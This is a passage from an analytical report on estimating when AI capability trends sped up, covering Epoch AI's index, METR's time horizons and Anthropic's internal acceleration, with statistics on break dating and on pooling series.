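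September 2024 is not an independent estimate, because Epoch AI sorted the models by type and did not search for a date. It also cautions that the division is untidy because several changes came within a few months of each other: models began to produce written reasoning, companies let them use more computing power per answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, made up a larger share of training.

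Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. A smooth curve has no break date, but a search for one will still return a date. If a series follows a quadratic curve and the observations are evenly spaced, the best-fitting single bend falls in the middle of the record, and each extra month of data moves it half a month later. A perfect quadratic sampled at the 17 dates in the ECI frontier would produce a bend in autumn 2023, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

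Later data can distinguish a real break from a smooth acceleration, because after a real break the estimated date and the new slope both stay the same. So far the ECI behaves more like a series with a real break. The reasoning line was still straight in June 2026, at 14 points a year, and a smooth acceleration should have made it steeper by then.

### Did Anthropic speed up again in late 2025?

The strongest claim of a second break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They base their public case on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses both internal and external benchmarks.

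*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is for the speed-up, not the date. With other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

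When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later gains look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't assess most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a summary from a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. According to that summary, a mix of causes may have started the speed-up in late 2025, but AI assistance is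 probably the main reason it has continued.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), replied that the two breaks may be one change that reached two companies at different times. In this view, the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models then held most of the records, so the company's trend became nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, in which case its break would be little evidence that AI is speeding up research.

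As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's public September 2026 scores to show how many points a year each company's own record rose.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 to 1 March 2024 | 0 | 10.9 |
| 1 March 2024 to 1 October 2025 | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 October 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 12.8 | 17.0 |

OpenAI's pace changed abruptly in 2024 and Anthropic's hardly did, which supports nostalgebraist's main point. The zero in the table exaggerates the contrast, since no other OpenAI model beat GPT-4's March 2023 record for a year. The table also supports a modest later rise for Anthropic, of 1.3 times. The rise is 1.8 times if the last period ends on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A company's record moves in steps, so a comparison over less than a year depends heavily on its end date.

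The industry frontier did not speed up a second time, rising by about 15 points a year in the middle period and 14 in the last. As nostalgebraist points out, two successive doublings would have made progress four times as fast as before 2024. A break at one company may therefore not appear in an industry-wide series, and a break at the leading company can look like a change across the whole industry.

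METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about the cause of the break than about its date. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A one-time change in training methods should make the trend line steeper but still straight, whereas AI that keeps improving its own development should make it keep steepening. One year of scores is too little data to distinguish the two.

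Sources also disagree about whether progress jumped once, sped up, or did both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the scores well. If both changes occurred, a fit without a jump would exaggerate the change in slope and could date it too early, as may have happened with the ECI in 2024.

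### Has the time horizon changed course?

A second break in AI progress should also show up in the time horizon if it affects more than one company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's time-horizon series with new tasks that take people much longer, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR's previous version gave 89 days since 2024, so the new estimate shows no sign of a further speed-up. This is weak evidence against one, because the two versions use different tasks and a single average rate can hide a recent change.

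The update also suggests that these dates may not apply to every kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgment. Models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI had given a similar warning in April. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The 2024 break may therefore apply only to checkable work, and progress on other work could have changed at another time or not at all.

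### How the chosen date changes the speed-up

The choice of break date can matter a lot, as Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview shows. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the model's system card (the technical document released with its announcement), reports two estimates of the change in Anthropic's index, each using a different earlier model to mark the break.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up | Days from break to Mythos Preview |
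|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 61 |

Moving the break ten weeks later more than doubled the estimated speed-up. The slope before the break barely changed, because it is estimated from a long record. After the break, both fitted lines climb about 11 points to reach Mythos Preview, but the line with the later break does so in less than half the time.

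The larger figure also depended almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, and the essay concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. It considers an unusually large training run as one possible explanation, although a guess of 10²⁷ operations would put the model close to the long-run trend in compute. Estimates based on more models have stayed near the lower figure. Mowshowitz reports about 1.7 from a later system card, then 1.9 after METR added the unreleased models.

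The estimated speed-up depends much less on the exact break date for the 2024 break. In the refits of the ECI frontier, moving the break from October 2023 to December 2024 lowers the speed-up only from 2.0 to 1.85, because there are eleven months of records even after December 2024. An analyst who estimates a speed-up soon after it began should report the result for several possible break dates.

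The choice can affect whether progress meets a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models. Under the policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and AI is a plausible cause. A speed-up of 1.86 is just below the required doubling, and one of 4.28 is far above it. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

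## How much precision would pooling AI series add?

Pooling would probably make the date of the 2024 speed-up only a few months more precise. Adding METR's time horizon to the ECI might narrow the 90% interval from about ten months on either side to seven or eight. Most other AI series would add less, because they are short or noisy, or largely repeat what the ECI already measures.

No published study appears to have estimated one break date jointly from several AI series, so any figure for the gain in precision is only an illustration. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) came closest in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the method behind the ECI to merge 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index, then searched that index for a break, which they found in April 2024. Merging the benchmarks first isn't quite the same as pooling, but it loses little precision when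 every series bends in the same way. Epoch AI's interval therefore already includes much of the gain from combining benchmarks.

### From Epoch AI's fit to an interval

Epoch AI published enough detail about its bent line to apply the variance formula for a change of slope:

1. The Akaike criterion for the fit is 43.6. For n points, p parameters and a sum of squared errors S, the criterion is n × log(S/n) + 2p. With 17 points and four parameters, S is 138.
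2. Dividing 138 by 13, the number of points minus the number of parameters, gives a noise variance of about 10.6. A typical model therefore misses the line by 3.3 points.
3. The slope rises by 7.1 points a year, and 59% of the record comes before the break. The variance of the date is 4 × 10.6 / (17 × 0.59 × 0.41 × 7.1²), or about 0.20.
4. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.45 years. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 9 months, on either side.

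The formula's interval is 18 months wide in total, close to the 17 months of Epoch AI's bootstrap interval. But the formula always gives a symmetric interval, while the bootstrap interval runs from almost 13 months before the best date to just over 4 months after it.

Suppose other series were exactly as informative as the ECI and changed slope at the same time. The table shows the 90% interval from pooling them, for different correlations between their noise.

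| Number of series | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.9 months | ±8.9 months | ±8.9 months |
| 2 | ±6.3 | ±7.7 | ±8.4 |
| 4 | ±4.5 | ±7.0 | ±8.2 |
| 9 | ±3.0 | ±6.6 | ±8.1 |
| No limit | 0 | ±6.3 | ±8.0 |

Four independent series would halve the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would narrow it by less than a third.

### What would the time horizon add?

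The time horizon is the best candidate for a second series. In Epoch AI's table, 15 models set a record for it between November 2019 and November 2025. A line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons, with a bend in October 2024, rises by 1.8 doublings a year before the bend and 2.6 after it, which is close to the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI reports. A typical record is a third of a doubling, or about 25%, away from the line.

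With the models' actual release dates, the crossing-lines method behind the formula gives a 90% interval of ±7 months for the time horizon. For the ECI it gives ±9.7 months, slightly more than with evenly spaced dates.

The time horizon may be less informative than this suggests. METR's 95% intervals for individual models usually run from about half the estimate to nearly double it, which implies a standard error of almost half a doubling. The records scatter less than that around the line, probably because every model attempts the same tasks. If those tasks suit AI, all the horizons rise together and the bend doesn't move. If the errors were independent across models, the interval for the bend's date would be ±10 months. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human completion times widens METR's intervals by 14%, which would add about another month.

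Pooling has to allow for the correlation between the two series. After subtracting each trend, 11 of the record-setting horizon models that also have ECI scores show a correlation of about 0.4. With so few models, the true value could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Assuming that the errors in the two dates have the same correlation gives these 90% intervals:

| Size of the noise in the time horizon | Time horizon alone | Pooled with the ECI, independent | Pooled with the ECI, correlation of 0.4 |
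|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the line | ±7.0 months | ±5.7 months | ±6.6 months |
| METR's measurement error | ±10.3 | ±7.0 | ±8.3 |

In the first row, nearly all the improvement over the ECI's ±9.7 months comes from using the time horizon. Combining the two series reduces the uncertainty by less than half a month compared with using the time horizon alone.

The size of the slope change matters even more, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post about METR's newer task set, puts the doubling time at 7 months before 2024 and about 3.5 months since. That is a change of 1.7 doublings a year, twice the change in Epoch AI's data. If the bend is that sharp, the time horizon alone would date it to within three to five months, and the ECI would add almost nothing. However, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell partly because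 METR changed its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also keeps the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early part of the trend mixes two sets of tasks.

The unit of measurement could also affect the bend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

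The record horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, the month of Epoch AI's break. So the models were crossing the easy stretch just before the break, and their horizons grew faster than their ability. If we plotted difficulty instead of horizon, the line before the break would be flatter and the bend sharper, and the date of the break might also change.

### What would training compute add?

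The published data on training compute don't allow a useful fit. Of the 33 models in Epoch AI's time-horizon table, only 15 have a figure for compute, and only seven of those set a record. A bent line has four parameters, so seven points would leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

A hypothetical case gives an upper limit on the precision gained by pooling. Suppose compute figures existed for 17 evenly spaced models, each as uncertain as the figure for GPT-5, and that compute growth rose from 4.5-fold to 8-fold a year in April 2024. The interval for the break date from compute alone would extend about two years either side. Pooling compute with the ECI would narrow the ECI's interval by only 6%, even if the two series' errors were independent.

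The benchmark and compute series might not be independent, because Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores for several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A speed-up in the scores would then also appear in the compute series, even if companies had not changed how much compute they used.

The supply of AI chips may be a better series, since it doesn't depend on benchmarks or on when companies release models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But companies install chips before they train models on them, so a speed-up in chip supply could come well before a speed-up in benchmark scores. An analyst would need to know the delay to treat the two speed-ups as a shared break.

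### Why AI series overlap

AI series agree less closely than their high correlations make it appear. The index that Ho and colleagues built accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, a correlation of 0.92. Most of that correlation comes from both series rising over time. Only the correlation between their deviations from trend matters for dating a break.

Benchmarks remain correlated even after analysts adjust for some shared influences. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks. One underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of their shared variation, and for 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release dates. Zhu also cites a study by Kearns in which the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. Neither study measures the noise around the frontier, but a correlation near 0.5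 seems a reasonable assumption.

Part of the overlap comes from shared data. The mathematics index that Epoch AI tested in April 2026 includes FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that also feeds into the ECI. METR publishes both 50% and 80% time horizons, which follow similar trends in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Both come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so treating them as two series would add almost no information. Similarly, Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark in half would double its weight in their index without adding any data.

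Even series based on separate tests include the same models with the same release dates. An unusually good model is above the trend in every series. If no company releases a better model for a year, every series has the same gap.

The measurements may also share a bias. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a forum post, argues that benchmarks aren't independent of the models they measure, so a common measurement artefact could explain why the ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. For example, developers may have started training their models more heavily on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Pooling would then date the change in training more precisely, but not a change in general ability.

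A more independent series would measure something that developers don't train for, but progress on such tasks may not have sped up. An example is WeirdML, the coding benchmark that showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's April analysis. Its noise may be less closely related to the ECI's, but without a bend, it can't help estimate the break date.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every score is equally noisy, but the six ECI records before the break produce 111 of the 138 units of squared error, and the 11 after it produce only 27. Estimating the noise separately on each side widens the interval from ±9.7 months to ±14. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the line before the break.

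New models can't improve that line, and neither can a second series that begins in 2023 or later. More reliable scores for models released between 2021 and early 2024 would help most. Researchers could get some of these scores by running old models on more benchmarks, but companies have withdrawn many of those models. Epoch AI normally leaves models released before 2023 out of the ECI because so few benchmark scores exist for them, but it relaxed that rule for this analysis.

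Weighting scores by their precision would help if the analyst knew how precise they were. GPT-4's ECI interval is 18 points wide and GPT-5 Pro's is 4.5, so if measurement error were the only noise, GPT-4 should get about a sixteenth of GPT-5 Pro's weight. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026).

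The newest time horizons are measured less precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that long and often has to guess how long they would take people. The standard error is about twice that of a typical model from 2024, so this measurement should get about a quarter of the weight. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and it doesn't test every notable model. If it skips one that would have set a record, the line jumps at the next model it tests.

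Tracking only record-setting models also introduces a bias, because a model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high. This effect grows with the number of models competing for the record. Suppose 3 equally good models competed at the break and 10 did two years later, each with a measurement error of 2 points. The expected record would rise by 1.4 points even if no model improved. That is about 0.7 points a year, a tenth of the estimated change in slope. The bias is small, but every series that tracks the same companies would have it, so pooling wouldn't remove it.

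An analyst can also make the interval far too narrow by counting records more than once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* checks its results on several versions of each series, including one that repeats each record daily until a new one replaces it. Repeating records is reasonable for comparing forecasts, but the formula would treat the 17 ECI records as more than 1,400 independent observations and shrink the interval from ±9 months to less than ±1 month.

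### If there was no single break

The pooled date means little if progress accelerated smoothly. In that case, each fitted bend falls near the middle of its record, so series that cover the same years will give similar dates even if nothing happened at that time. For example, four series of evenly spaced observations that follow the same quadratic curve from March 2023 to November 2025 would all seem to bend around July 2024. Pooling them would give a narrow interval around that date.

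The search often finds a speed-up where none exists. Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate and counted how often the slope after the best-fitting break exceeded the slope before it by more than a set ratio. This happened in 38% of the simulations on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to prove them.

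*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead models the time horizon as a combination of S-shaped curves for base models and reasoning. Within that framework, S-shaped growth fitted the data much better than exponential growth. Each curve has an inflection point, where growth is fastest, but no bend, so a break date estimated from a bent line would mark a different event. The model also predicted that capabilities would soon level off, but they had not done so by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

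A further speed-up would also make the 2024 break harder to date. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If later models stay above that trend, a fit that allows only one bend will tend to place it after the 2024 break. The analyst would then have to end the data series earlier or allow a second bend.

### How far apart can the true dates be?

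Even a modest difference between the true dates can cancel the gain from pooling. The table shows how precisely the pooled date locates the bend in any one series, again assuming that each series is as informative as the ECI and would date its own bend to within ±8.9 months.

| Standard deviation of the true dates | Four independent series | Four series, correlation of 0.5 | Nine independent series |
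|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | ±4.5 months | ±7.0 months | ±3.0 months |
| 3 | ±6.2 | ±8.2 | ±5.5 |
| 6 | ±9.6 | ±11.1 | ±9.8 |

With a spread of 3 months, pooling four correlated series improves on using a single one by less than a month. If the spread is 6 months, the analyst would do better to date each series separately, even if all nine were independent.

Spreads of this size are plausible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason before answering, in February 2025. If reasoning models caused the speed-up, the break dates in separate series for these three companies would differ by up to five months.

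The data can't show whether the spread is small enough for pooling to help. The estimated breaks in the ECI and the time horizon are about six months apart, but the standard error of that gap is also about six months, so the estimates are consistent with identical dates and with dates a year apart.
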